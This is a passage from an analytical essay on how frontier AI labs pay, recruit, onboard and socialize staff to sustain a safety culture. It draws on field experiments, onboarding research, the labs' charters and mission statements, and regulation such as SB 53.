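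Candidates' other job options may matter too. In Mexico, better pay attracted people with higher previous earnings, who also reported somewhat more commitment to public service. In Uganda, applicants had much the same education and income whatever pay the leaflet promised. Deserranno suggests that the candidates may have been too similar for higher pay to attract more able people.

The employers also chose differently. The panels in Zambia mostly looked for ability, and the most able applicants happened to be committed. Deserranno reports that BRAC gave priority to educated candidates who valued the job's effect on the community, but it still hired less socially motivated people in the high-pay villages because many of the people it wanted had not applied. This result is the most worrying one for a lab that relies on a values interview, because better interviewers wouldn't have solved BRAC's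 problem.

### Salaries beyond the experiments

The sums at frontier labs are much larger. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers in August 2026. The raise in Mexico was one third, which moved the job from about the 65th to the 80th percentile of local wages. None of the three experiments tested pay that could make an ordinary employee rich within a few years.

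The simple model is still somewhat useful. Once a job pays more than anyone's alternative, pay no longer separates people who value the mission from those who don't, because both apply. A lab's offer has probably passed that point for many engineers, but it may not have for the most sought-after researchers, whose alternative is another lab. A researcher who turns down twice the money from a rival gives something up to join Anthropic, even if her salary looks large to outsiders, while an engineer whose next best offer is an ordinary software job gives up no pay. So a lab that pays less than its rivals learns something about how much the researchers it most fears losing value the mission, but very little about most of its other applicants.

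High pay may also mislead applicants less at a lab than it did in Uganda, because they can read a great deal about Anthropic before they apply. But they also read that its employees are getting rich, which could put off someone who wanted to join a cautious research organization.

The economists' findings may also not apply to AI labs because they measured different motives. Someone who wants their neighbours to be healthy won't necessarily be willing to hold back a product. None of the three studies recorded whether recruits reported their own mistakes or objected to a superior's decision.

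### How the labs pay

Mills reported that Anthropic gives candidates a standard offer, which they can accept or decline but not negotiate. This removes one advantage of collecting rival offers and keeps people who bargain hard from earning more than equally skilled colleagues who dislike bargaining.

The policy came under pressure in 2025, when Meta made exceptionally large offers to researchers at other labs. Dario Amodei said on the Big Technology Podcast that July that Anthropic would not match them individually. He said it would be unfair to pay one employee ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, happened to pick her. Refusing to match offers also works as a screen, since employees who would leave for more money can do so. It is a much better test than asking people how they would feel about losing money, because those with an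 offer have to choose.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar appeal to mission. In June 2025 he said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He said a company won't build a good culture if it attracts people with guaranteed money instead of the work and the mission. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a small number of senior people could get offers that large, and that the money wasn't a simple signing bonus. Both men had a motive to slant their accounts. OpenAI also competed on money. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year.

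Anthropic matches employees' donations of shares to charity one for one, up to 25% of their equity grant, according to its careers page. An employee with a grant worth $4 million could give away $1 million and have Anthropic add another $1 million. Employees who plan to keep all their shares get nothing from the match, so in principle it makes Anthropic's offer more attractive only to generous people, whereas a higher salary would appeal to everyone. But generosity is only loosely related to caution about AI, and an employee who intends to give away a large sum has a reason to want the share price to rise.

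The part that employees can keep has become very large. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the average stake among its 5,300 employees was worth more than $40 million at the offer price, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. An estimated 598 employees, or about 11% of the staff, held more than $100 million each, not counting the founders. Their holdings pull up the average, so a typical employee probably has much less than $40 million. The average also isn't comparable with OpenAI's $1.5 million, which was one year's pay, because it includes years of growth in the shares.

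### When more people come for the money

Mills attributed the report of Amodei's doubts about newer employees' motives to one unnamed person familiar with the matter. Fore described a related worry, that the enormous financial incentives could make it harder to keep people who are genuinely committed to the mission. Fore's account overlaps with Mills's and cites it, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Neither Mills nor Fore says how many employees Amodei had in mind or what they had done to make him doubt them.

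Amodei has described recruits' motives more warmly in public. Fore quotes a November 2026 blog post in which Amodei said that many people had joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks these recruits to give that reason to the companies they turned down, in the hope that those companies will copy the practice. This may well improve rivals' policies, but what recruits tell him is weak evidence of why they join, because new employees would naturally give their chief executive a flattering reason.

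A change in who applies can cancel the benefit of a values interview. In the earlier screening example, when the sincere share of finalists fell from 40% to 20%, the sincere share of hires fell from 64% to 40%. The lab would have had that same 40% before the change without a values interview. To get back to 64%, its interviewers would have to pass only about 11% of the insincere finalists instead of 30%, while still passing 80% of the sincere ones.

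The share of sincere people can fall in two ways, which call for different responses. High pay may add applicants without driving anyone away. Suppose the lab now has 200 finalists, including the same 40 sincere people, and the interview passes 32 of the 40 along with 48 others. A second check, such as talking to former colleagues, could help pick out those 32. But if pay has changed the lab's reputation, as it changed the villagers' view of the job in Uganda, some of the 40 will not apply, and a better check can't reach them. The lab would have to change what outsiders believe about it, or approach people who would never have answered an advertisement.

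Amodei's reported doubts are about newer staff, but the flotation also enriched people who joined when the shares were worth little, and their reasons for working there may have changed since. Ashraf and colleagues gave each new recruit in Zambia 50 beans to divide among cards naming possible benefits of the job. After the training, when they knew what the career opportunities were, people who had answered the community posters put 27% more weight on those opportunities and 15% less on serving the community. They were describing the job's benefits rather than their own values, so this doesn't show that they cared less. But it suggests that a person who joined for the mission can come to see the same job differently once it offers something else.

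### Why people stay

Staying at a lab for years despite offers from elsewhere might show a commitment that interviewers can only ask about. In May 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire, which tracks the careers of technology workers, published figures that seemed to favour Anthropic. Of the employees Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier, 80% were still there at the end of their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and almost 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

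Shares could explain much of this. Technology companies usually grant shares that employees earn in stages, often over four years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the rest. Suppose an engineer joins with a four-year grant worth $1 million, and the share price rises tenfold in her first two years. The half she has yet to earn is now worth $5 million, or $2.5 million for each remaining year. She would probably stay whether or not she still cared about the mission.

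Neither explanation fits all the figures. DeepMind kept nearly as many people as Anthropic, although it belongs to Google and its staff had no fast-rising startup shares. It isn't known for an unusual values interview either, so strong retention doesn't seem to require one. OpenAI lost a third of its recruits within two years even though its shares had also risen steeply, so valuable shares don't guarantee that people stay. The board's dismissal and reinstatement of Altman in November 2023 may have contributed to those departures.

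Moves between labs are harder to explain by unvested shares, because engineers who left OpenAI for Anthropic had to give some up. They may have preferred Anthropic's approach to safety, but they may also have expected its shares to rise faster from a lower starting price. A company that is hiring quickly will in any case gain more people from its rivals than it loses to them. SignalFire's two-year figures also cover only people who joined by early 2023, when Anthropic was small, so they are weak evidence about the thousands who joined later.

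Anthropic could learn more from its own records by comparing employees who have many shares still to earn with similar colleagues who have already earned most of theirs. If the second group leaves much more often, the unearned shares were probably keeping people at the company. The flotation makes the comparison more useful, since employees who can sell their shares no longer need the salary.

A study that used retention to measure commitment would also have to look at where departing employees go. Someone who sells their shares and retires at 34 may have been there mainly for the money, but someone who leaves to fund independent safety research may have been among the most committed people at the company. Both count as departures in a retention figure, and an employee who stays because their next batch of shares is worth $2 million counts as a success.

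## Onboarding and what newcomers learn from it

An engineer can join a lab for good reasons and still not know what to do when she finds a bug in a safety test the day before a launch. She has to learn whom to tell, which tests the lab requires before a release, and how colleagues treat someone who delays one. The lab can teach some of this during onboarding. She learns the rest by watching how her colleagues work, even if it differs from what she was taught.

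### What outsiders know about the labs' programmes

Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic's attempts to hire someone to run its onboarding sessions. In an undated job ad, Anthropic describes a two-day "bi-weekly" programme, presumably meaning every two weeks. Whoever runs it must turn the company's "approach to AI safety and our cultural principles" into experiences that new hires carry into their work. Individual teams have their own onboarding leads, so the introduction continues after the two days. As the company expands abroad, the person running the programme also helps decide whether to keep it centralised or let each region adapt its own.

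A reposted ad for a job with the same title, Anthropic's *Global Onboarding Program Manager*, adds that the manager arranges a buddy for new hires and plans for classes of varying size. Anthropic wants the sessions to leave people "energized and excited about their Anthropic journey". An engineer could feel that way without knowing how to object to a weak safety case. Without a timetable or reading list, outsiders can't tell how much of the two days is spent on safety rather than laptops and payroll, or whether new hires have to read the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic sets out the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more dangerous.

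New hires learn some of a lab's norms before their first day. When Anthropic was recruiting Vendrov in 2022, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. Vendrov learned from this what the founders expected of themselves, and perhaps what they hoped for from him.

Outsiders know much less about onboarding at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that when he arrived and asked about the next quarter's roadmap, he was told there wasn't one. By his account, the company grew from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 while he was there, so many of the colleagues a newcomer might ask were also new. His story is about product planning, and OpenAI may teach its safety rules more methodically. DeepMind can draw on Google's long-running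 orientation for new employees, but it isn't clear what DeepMind adds about the risks of AI.

### Telling rivals why

Dario Amodei also asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and some do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents this as part of a "Race to the Top", which relies on companies competing for the same recruits and customers. He writes that once a few candidates have mentioned a practice, other companies become much more interested in it "almost without fail". Fore reports that at a 2024 conference he described a more formal version, in which the recruit writes the rival a document listing her reasons. After about five of these, he said, the other company "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing. This is Amodei's account of his own recruiting, and rivals might explain their decisions differently.

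The request could also affect the person who carries it out, because people often stick to what they have said openly. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard had students judge the lengths of lines while other people gave wrong answers. Students who had first written down and signed their own judgement gave in to the group much less often than those who had written nothing. A recruit who has told a rival in writing that she chose Anthropic for its careful testing may likewise find it harder to approve a careless test.

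Money complicates this. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell the next participant that a very dull task had been enjoyable. Those paid $1 later rated the task more highly than those paid $20, apparently because $20 was a good enough reason to have said it. A new engineer with a large share grant also has an obvious reason for joining besides the one she gives. The comparison is loose, since the students were lying and the engineer may not be, and psychologists now doubt parts of the theory behind the experiment. A joint test of a related prediction by 39 laboratories, reported in 2024, found that students who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the position they had argued, compared with students who wrote about something neutral. But whether they had felt free to refuse made no difference, although under the theory it should matter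 a great deal. So writing out a case for something probably strengthens belief in it a little, for reasons that are still unclear.

The recruit commits herself to a particular practice, which the lab can later change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally in the third version of its scaling policy. Suppose a recruit had named those commitments in her letter. Like other people who want to seem consistent, she might object to the change more strongly than her colleagues, since she had told another company that the commitments were why she joined, or she might decide that she had really admired the new policy all along.

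### Organized and improvised starts

Research on how organizations receive newcomers usually begins with John Van Maanen and Edgar Schein, who in 1979 described six choices every organization makes, often without noticing. In 1986, Gareth Jones grouped the options into two sets, calling the more organized set institutionalized and the more improvised set individualized.

| What the organization decides | Institutionalized | Individualized |
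|---|---|---|
| Company | Newcomers train as a group | Each newcomer learns alone |
| Setting | Training takes place apart from the regular work | The newcomer learns on the job |
| Order | The steps follow a set sequence | The steps come in any order |
| Timing | The newcomer knows when each stage ends | The newcomer has no timetable |
| Examples to follow | An experienced colleague shows how to do the job | The newcomer has nobody to copy |
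| Identity | The organization welcomes the person as she is | The organization tries to change who she is |

Onboarding at a police academy is largely institutionalized, since recruits train as a class and learn from serving officers. A researcher who gets a laptop and a hard problem on her first morning has an individualized start. Anthropic's two-day classes and buddies put its onboarding towards the institutionalized end, at least for the first week. The last row of the table is contentious, because Van Maanen and Schein expected organizations to produce conformity by stripping away a newcomer's identity, but Jones classed that tactic as individualized.

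Jones surveyed business school graduates a few months into their jobs. Those with an institutionalized start tended to accept the job as they found it, while those with an individualized start were more inclined to change how they did it. In 2007, Talya Bauer and colleagues combined results from 70 samples of newcomers and found that institutionalized tactics were associated with a clearer idea of the job, more confidence and better acceptance by colleagues. Newcomers with these advantages were more satisfied, performed better and were less likely to leave. Alan Saks and colleagues published a second meta-analysis the same year. It confirmed many of these benefits but also found, as Jones had, that newcomers who experienced institutionalized tactics were more willing to keep the job as it was.

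A lab needs its staff to conform in some ways and question things in others. It wants an engineer to run every required evaluation before a release, even when she thinks one is pointless, and to notice when a new model can do something dangerous that none of them covers. A thorough induction could make her more likely to run the evaluations but less likely to notice what they miss. Leaving newcomers alone might not solve this, because an anxious person who doesn't know the rules may copy whoever sits nearest rather than think of something better. A lab could instead teach the fixed rules formally, such as who may approve a release, and then ask newcomers to look for gaps in them before they get used to how the lab works.

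Most of these studies are surveys, so they can't show that the tactics caused the results. A company that organizes its inductions well probably does other things well too.

### How much of the fit comes from hiring

New staff who hold the lab's values after a year may have been hired for those values or may have acquired them after joining. Jennifer Chatman tried to separate the two explanations in a 1991 study of 171 new auditors at eight large American accounting firms. Auditors are a useful comparison for AI labs because their job sometimes requires them to refuse what a paying client wants.

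Recruits sorted 54 cards bearing values such as "being careful" and "risk taking" by how much they wanted each one in a workplace. Experienced staff sorted the same cards to describe their firm. Chatman measured how well the two orders matched when the recruits arrived and again about a year later. Recruits who matched their firm at the start adjusted more quickly. But those who spent more time with a mentor and went to more of the firm's social events matched it better a year later, even after accounting for their initial match. Recruits who matched their firm more closely were more satisfied and stayed longer.

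Selection and socialization both contributed, but it is hard to measure how much each did. A recruit who already shares a firm's values probably enjoys its parties more and goes to more of them, so some of the parties' apparent effect may be due to hiring. The cards also recorded what people said they wanted, not how they would act. Even so, the experiences that predicted a closer match took months of contact with colleagues, which a lab can't compress into a two-day class.

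### The experiment at Wipro

Researchers have seldom run experiments on new hires' first day. In one, published in 2013, Daniel Cable, Francesca Gino and Bradley Staats changed one hour of the orientation for some of the call-centre agents who joined the Indian company Wipro between November 2010 and January 2011. The agents answered questions from other firms' customers, in an industry where 50% to 70% of staff left every year.

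A control group of 408 agents had Wipro's usual induction, which focused on skills and general information about the firm. Another 101 had an extra hour about the company. A senior leader and a star performer each spoke for 15 minutes about Wipro's values and why it was an outstanding place to work. The agents in this group then wrote down what made them proud to join and discussed their answers.

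The remaining 96 spent an hour focused on themselves. A senior leader explained how the job would let them express who they were, and they worked alone on a puzzle about surviving in a life raft. They then answered questions such as which three words best described them and when they had acted the way they were "born to act", and used their answers to introduce themselves to their future colleagues. They also received a badge and two sweatshirts with their own names on them, while the other special group received the same items with the company's name.

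By the end of May 2011, 55% of the 605 agents had left. The rate in the control group was 47% higher than among those who had talked about themselves and 16% higher than among those who had heard about the company, or roughly 59% for the control group, 40% for the group that talked about themselves and 51% for the company group. After adjusting for differences between the agents, the researchers couldn't distinguish the company talk's effect on departures from that of the usual induction. Customers of one client also rated 97 agents. Those who had talked about themselves scored about ten points higher out of 100 than the control group, but their scores weren't clearly different from the company group's.

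This effect is large for a one-hour session and two sweatshirts, and there is reason to doubt its size. The researchers assigned recruits to each version in whole batches rather than individually, and the batches went on to serve different clients at different sites. Forty-three of the agents who heard the company talk served a client that nobody in the other groups did. The group that talked about themselves also had more work experience on average, and experienced agents were less likely to quit anyway. The researchers adjusted for experience, but such a large difference suggests the groups may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

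Gino's involvement raises another doubt. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reported that Harvard stripped her of tenure in May 2025 after an internal investigation into her research. Gino has denied wrongdoing. Her collaborators used a website, Many Co-Authors, to record who had handled the data in their joint papers. Cable and Staats both stated there that she had no part in collecting the Wipro data. Cable wrote that Staats had led that work, and that they both still had the data and had reproduced the results. An agreement with the company prevents them from publishing the data. The paper also reported a laboratory experiment with students, which Gino led. Her co-authors have never seen the raw data from that experiment, so it is best disregarded.

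If the field result holds, it counts slightly against Anthropic's approach, since the company's ads suggest sessions closer to the company talk. Pride in their employer did little to keep people at Wipro. But the experiment measured whether people stayed in a stressful job, not whether they adopted a norm. Someone who tells her team that she always double-checks may find it easier to speak up when she finds a fault, though the Wipro experiment didn't test this.

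### Hands-on training

Workplace safety training is older than AI, and there is better evidence on it. In 2006 Michael Burke and colleagues combined 95 studies of health and safety training, covering almost 21,000 workers. They sorted the training by how much trainees had to do. Lectures, videos and pamphlets required the least, and courses that tested people and gave them feedback came in the middle. The most demanding methods had trainees practise the task, watch and copy good performance, or work through problems with an instructor.

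People learned more from more engaging training, and fewer accidents, illnesses and injuries followed. The most engaging methods were roughly three times as effective as the least engaging at building knowledge and skill. Burke and colleagues thought this was because practice and discussion make people reflect on what they are doing and work out causes and effects, which helps them handle events the training didn't cover. A follow-up study in 2011 found that the advantage was large when the hazard was severe, such as toxic chemicals or explosions, but that less engaging methods did about as well when the hazard was mild.

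For a lab, the equivalent of practising with a respirator might be rehearsing situations in which its norms are hard to follow. An instructor could give new hires an evaluation report with a hidden error and a launch planned for the next morning, then have them explain the problem to an impatient colleague. They would learn how that feels and whether they know whom to call. The exercise would take an afternoon and would test what they had learned better than a quiz.

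These results may not fully apply to AI labs. Workers who handle chemicals can often see the hazard, and they or their colleagues get hurt when something goes wrong. An engineer who approves a dangerous model may see no harm for months, if ever, and the people harmed are likely to be strangers. Exercises could make that risk more vivid, but newcomers would still compare them with what happens at the next real launch.

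### The hidden curriculum

Medical schools have taught ethics formally for decades, and their experience suggests how newcomers may respond when formal training conflicts with daily practice. In 1994 Frederic Hafferty and Ronald Franks argued that students learn most of their professional ethics outside the ethics course, from how doctors talk in corridors, which mistakes they discuss and what earns a good evaluation. Educators call this the hidden curriculum. Students tend to follow it when it conflicts with the lectures, because it teaches them how to get on with the people who will judge them.

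In the same year, Chris Feudtner and colleagues published a survey of students in their clinical years at six Pennsylvania medical schools. Of the 665 who replied, 61% had seen members of their medical team do something they thought unethical, 58% had done something unethical themselves, and 62% felt they had lost some of their ethical principles. Students who had witnessed misconduct were more likely to say they had behaved improperly to fit in with the team. Only 36% of those surveyed replied, and students who felt guilty may have been more likely to answer. Still, the students recognized the behavior as unethical, which suggests they had learned the rules and then learned when people didn't follow them.

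The same could happen at a lab within a month. Suppose a new engineer hears at onboarding that anyone may delay a release over an unfinished test. In her third week, a senior researcher asks the team to launch now and write up the missing test later, and nobody objects. She learns that the lab doesn't follow the rule in practice. If the researcher had held the launch and a manager had thanked him in front of everyone, she would have learned the rule better than any session could teach it. The hidden curriculum can also be stricter than the official one, and at a very small lab it may have been the only one.

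A lab could look for this gap by asking new hires, after their first week and again six months later, what would happen to someone who delayed a launch. If the answers became more cynical, the lab would know that the problem was in its daily work, not its onboarding.

### What laws and raters ask for

California and the European Union have both begun to set rules on what labs tell their staff. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to give certain employees clear notice of their whistleblower rights. A developer can display a notice in the workplace, make sure new employees receive an equivalent one and periodically send it to remote staff. Or it can send a written notice every year and have staff acknowledge it. The duty covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical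 safety incidents, so a product engineer who happens to notice a problem may fall outside it. SB 53 also doesn't require labs to teach anyone how to judge whether a model is safe.

The law may discourage labs from promising regular safety training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published safety framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that includes such a promise in its framework takes on a legal risk that a company with a vaguer framework avoids.

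Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code commits them to promoting a "healthy risk culture" and lists possible signs of one. Leaders should explain the company's safety framework to staff, and employees should be able to challenge decisions about risk. Another sign is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns, aware of how to do so and familiar with the framework. Such a survey is a better test than attendance at a training session because it checks what staff learned. But these signs are examples rather than requirements, and a company that runs its own survey can choose questions that make it look good.

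*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* counts measures such as risk training and safety drills toward its score for risk culture. It separately scores whether staff can safely report that the company is breaking its own rules.

| Company | Risk culture | Speaking up |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 75% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 90% |
| xAI | 50% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 25% |

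Nvidia leads on risk culture because it promises regular safety drills and interviews its engineers about early signs of risk. But its framework offers little protection to engineers who report that the company ignored a drill's findings. The information-security training behind Anthropic's 50% teaches staff to protect its models from theft but not to hold back a launch. Anthropic scores much better on speaking up because it has promised an anonymous channel for reporting violations and protection from retaliation. xAI earned its 50% partly by writing that it may survey employees about important future developments in AI, so even a tentative commitment can help a company score higher than most.

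*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes outside inspections that would include periodic in-depth assessments of safety culture, with access to governance records and interviews with staff. People six months into the job would be particularly worth interviewing, because they have seen a few launches and most can still remember what the company told them in their first week.

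## Charters, memos and other internal writing

A new engineer will forget much of what she hears in her first week, but she can go back to a document. Spoken accounts also change as people pass them on. A founder explains to a team lead why the company once held back a model, the team lead gives a recruit a shorter version, and after a few more tellings the reason is lost. If the founder writes the explanation down, later employees can all read the same words, even after the founder has left.

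Unlike a list of rules, a written discussion can show new hires what staff disagreed about as well as what they decided. If staff once argued in an open channel about whether to delay a launch, someone who joins two years later can read the objections, see which ones changed a manager's mind, and check whether the people who raised them still work there.

A new hire may also read the whole archive without believing it. Leaders choose which decisions to write about and tend to pick those they can defend, and the archive leaves out objections that people were afraid to write down. In 2010 Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño combined more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work. They found that having a code of conduct made no detectable difference once they accounted for other features of the workplace, but people behaved better where they thought their employer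 enforced its code. Much of this research relied on surveys, and people who behave well may also think better of their employer. Still, it suggests that how managers use a document matters more than whether it exists.

### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles of fewer than 500 words, in April 2018. It wrote that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning that it would put humanity's interests first. Its most unusual promise was to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance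 that the rival would succeed within two years.

This promise is more useful to a newcomer than a general statement of good intent, because it describes a sacrifice and roughly when the company should make it. Employees could still disagree about whether that time has come. One who thinks Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, and likely to build AGI first, could say it has. A colleague could reply that no company racing to release products is "value-aligned". They might also disagree about what counts as AGI. In Big Think's *The chaos inside OpenAI*, the journalist Karen Hao recalls a joke from OpenAI's early days that every employee would define AGI differently.

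In a 2020 article for MIT Technology Review, based on three days at the office and nearly three dozen interviews, Hao described how OpenAI taught its staff the Charter. OpenAI had a promotion ladder that set out what it expected of technical staff at each level. At a lower level, employees had to understand the Charter and internalize it. Further up, they had to make sure their team's projects were consistent with it, and near the top they were responsible for improving it and holding colleagues to it. The ladder also affected pay. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), which summarized the article, described the Charter as having taken on a "quasi-religious quality".

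The ladder was OpenAI's own document, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on the tone of Hao's article, which some readers thought was unfair. The forum thread *Any response from OpenAI (or EA in general) about the Technology Review* repeats a complaint by the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati that the article had the tone of a hit piece "without an actual hit". It isn't known whether OpenAI still uses the ladder.

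A ladder like this gives managers a reason to discuss the Charter with everyone who wants a raise. But a manager can see only whether an engineer quotes the Charter, not whether he has internalized it, and an ambitious engineer could learn to describe whatever he was already doing in its terms. The requirement at higher levels is easier to check, because a manager can ask whether the engineer has ever told his team that a project didn't fit the Charter. The ladder also expected junior staff to absorb the Charter and only senior staff to improve it, which could reinforce the criticism that lab employees share beliefs nobody questions.

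### What OpenAI had done with its texts by 2026

In September 2024 OpenAI set up a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote its mission. The team's audience included OpenAI's own employees, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by the blog Ftrain. By February 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team and moved its seven members to other jobs, Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. A spokesperson said that the members were doing similar work elsewhere, and the company called the change routine, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. Achiam became chief futurist but had left by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). New hires may no longer have an obvious place to ask whether a project serves the mission. They may have lost little else, since seven people could not have taught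 the mission in person to a staff of thousands.

OpenAI also shortened the mission statement in its tax returns, where American nonprofits have to describe their mission every year. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) lists in order the six wordings OpenAI used in nine returns. In its returns for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI said it would build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its 2024 return, it cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

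News coverage focused on the missing word "safely". *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the returns year by year and shows that OpenAI had added the word only in 2022, although every earlier version had mentioned safe AI somewhere. The new sentence is also almost identical to the mission line in the 2018 Charter. OpenAI said its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal". That is plausible for "safely", but less so for the phrase about financial return. Gioino reports that OpenAI had raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI restructured into a more conventional company.

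The Charter gained some official backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. Delaware's attorney general agreed not to object, on conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). One condition requires the new company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Another requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the change, welcomed the condition about the Charter in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). But the group pointed out that OpenAI hadn't put the Charter's promise to help a rival in the new company's certificate of incorporation, which it would have to do to make the promise legally binding.

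Six months later, OpenAI's chief executive published a different list in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026): democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He repeats the mission sentence but doesn't mention the Charter or the promise to stop competing. The closest he comes to that promise is saying he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. He doesn't say what would trigger this, and OpenAI could do it while still competing. Altman also promises to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, but he doesn't explain how his five principles relate to the Charter's four.

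A new hire who wants to know whether OpenAI would ever stand aside for a safer rival can consult two documents. The older one, which Delaware's attorney general relies on, contains a promise to do so. OpenAI's chief executive wrote the newer one, which omits that promise. The new hire would probably see the newer document as the better guide to what her managers care about.

### Amodei's talks and Slack posts

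Anthropic relies more on one prolific author, Dario Amodei. Every two weeks he gives the company an hour-long talk, called Dario Vision Quest, with a document of three or four pages on product strategy, geopolitics and the AI industry. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, reports that Amodei described the talks on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 and said he spends a third or more of his time keeping the company's culture good.

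Between talks he answers questions and posts his thoughts on Slack, where Anthropic's leaders write in open channels called notebooks and staff reply. The business site Founded reports that his long posts get equally long replies, which together form "a running archive of the company's internal debates".

Rapid hiring makes such an archive more valuable. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees that February and more than twice as many by the time it went public in November, so more than half of its employees in November can't have been there for the winter's talks. If the documents and replies remain open to them, they can read what their colleagues argued about before they joined. But thousands of people can write far more than a new hire can read, so new hires will need someone to tell them which old arguments still matter.

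Amodei says he wants "a reputation of telling the company the truth about what's happening" and avoids what he calls "corpo speak". He thinks he can be entirely unfiltered because Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts. If the company hires enough people who would leak his posts, he will have to write as though reporters were reading, and new hires will get the guarded writing he wanted to avoid. Lawsuits give leaders another reason to be guarded, since an opponent can demand internal documents. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI made some of its founders' early emails public.

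A frank chief executive doesn't necessarily make junior staff frank. Quiroz-Gutierrez compares Amodei's style with the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, who founded the investment firm Bridgewater and encouraged employees to criticize senior colleagues. Some critics think such a culture can make people more closed off. An engineer who disagrees with Amodei in an open channel does so in front of the whole company. Some newcomers would find that openness encouraging, but others would first check how he had treated someone who disagreed with him. The public accounts come mostly from Amodei and unnamed employees, and they don't show how often employees disagree with him in their replies or whether he changes course when they do.

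Dario Amodei's public essays reach people before they apply. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes the good that powerful AI might do, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes its dangers. The essays may prompt engineers who share his worries to apply, but candidates who don't share them can also use the essays to prepare for the culture interview.

### Whose stories to tell

Much of what the labs circulate is written by leaders and describes decisions that leaders made. In *Stories about Values and Valuable Stories*, Martin (2016) tested whether stories about leaders are the best to tell newcomers, using an experiment with 632 new employees of a large Indian technology firm that valued putting others' interests ahead of one's own.

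The University of Notre Dame's *Stories Make Your Values Stick* describes how Martin arranged sessions in which members of the firm told newcomers four kinds of stories. The main character was either a leader or a low-level employee, and either upheld the firm's values or violated them. Martin then tracked how much the newcomers helped others and how often they misbehaved.

Newcomers who heard stories about low-level employees upholding the values helped more and misbehaved less than those who heard similar stories about leaders. When the stories were about someone violating the values, newcomers who heard about a leader misbehaved less but also helped less than those who heard about a low-level employee. Perhaps the leader's lapse alarmed them and they tried to avoid attention.

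New employees probably find it easier to imagine themselves as the low-level character, since many engineers will find a bug in their own work but few will decide whether to withhold a model from the market. So a lab might do better to tell newcomers about an engineer who reported her own faulty safety test the day before a launch than about the founders who left OpenAI. The story would have to be true, and it would backfire if newcomers learned that the engineer's manager had since passed her over for promotion.

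In *Our principles*, Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early language model. He calls this "a misplaced worry", though he credits it with leading OpenAI to its strategy of releasing models step by step. He also says OpenAI should err on the side of caution when it is uncertain. But people remember stories more easily than principles, and a newcomer could conclude from the GPT-2 story that caution tends to look foolish later.

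Martin's result about leaders' violations is awkward for a company that wants to be open about its mistakes. A lab doesn't want engineers who run every required test but never mention that a colleague's test looks wrong. A story in which a leader makes a mistake, admits it and thanks the person who noticed might avoid this problem, but Martin tested its elements separately.

The experiment took place at one firm, and everyday helping is a much smaller sacrifice than holding up a release. The Wipro experiment is weakly consistent with that experiment's result, since hearing from a senior leader and a star performer did little to keep new agents from leaving. But neither experiment shows whether a story heard in the first month still affects an engineer's behaviour two years later.

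### When a decision contradicts the text

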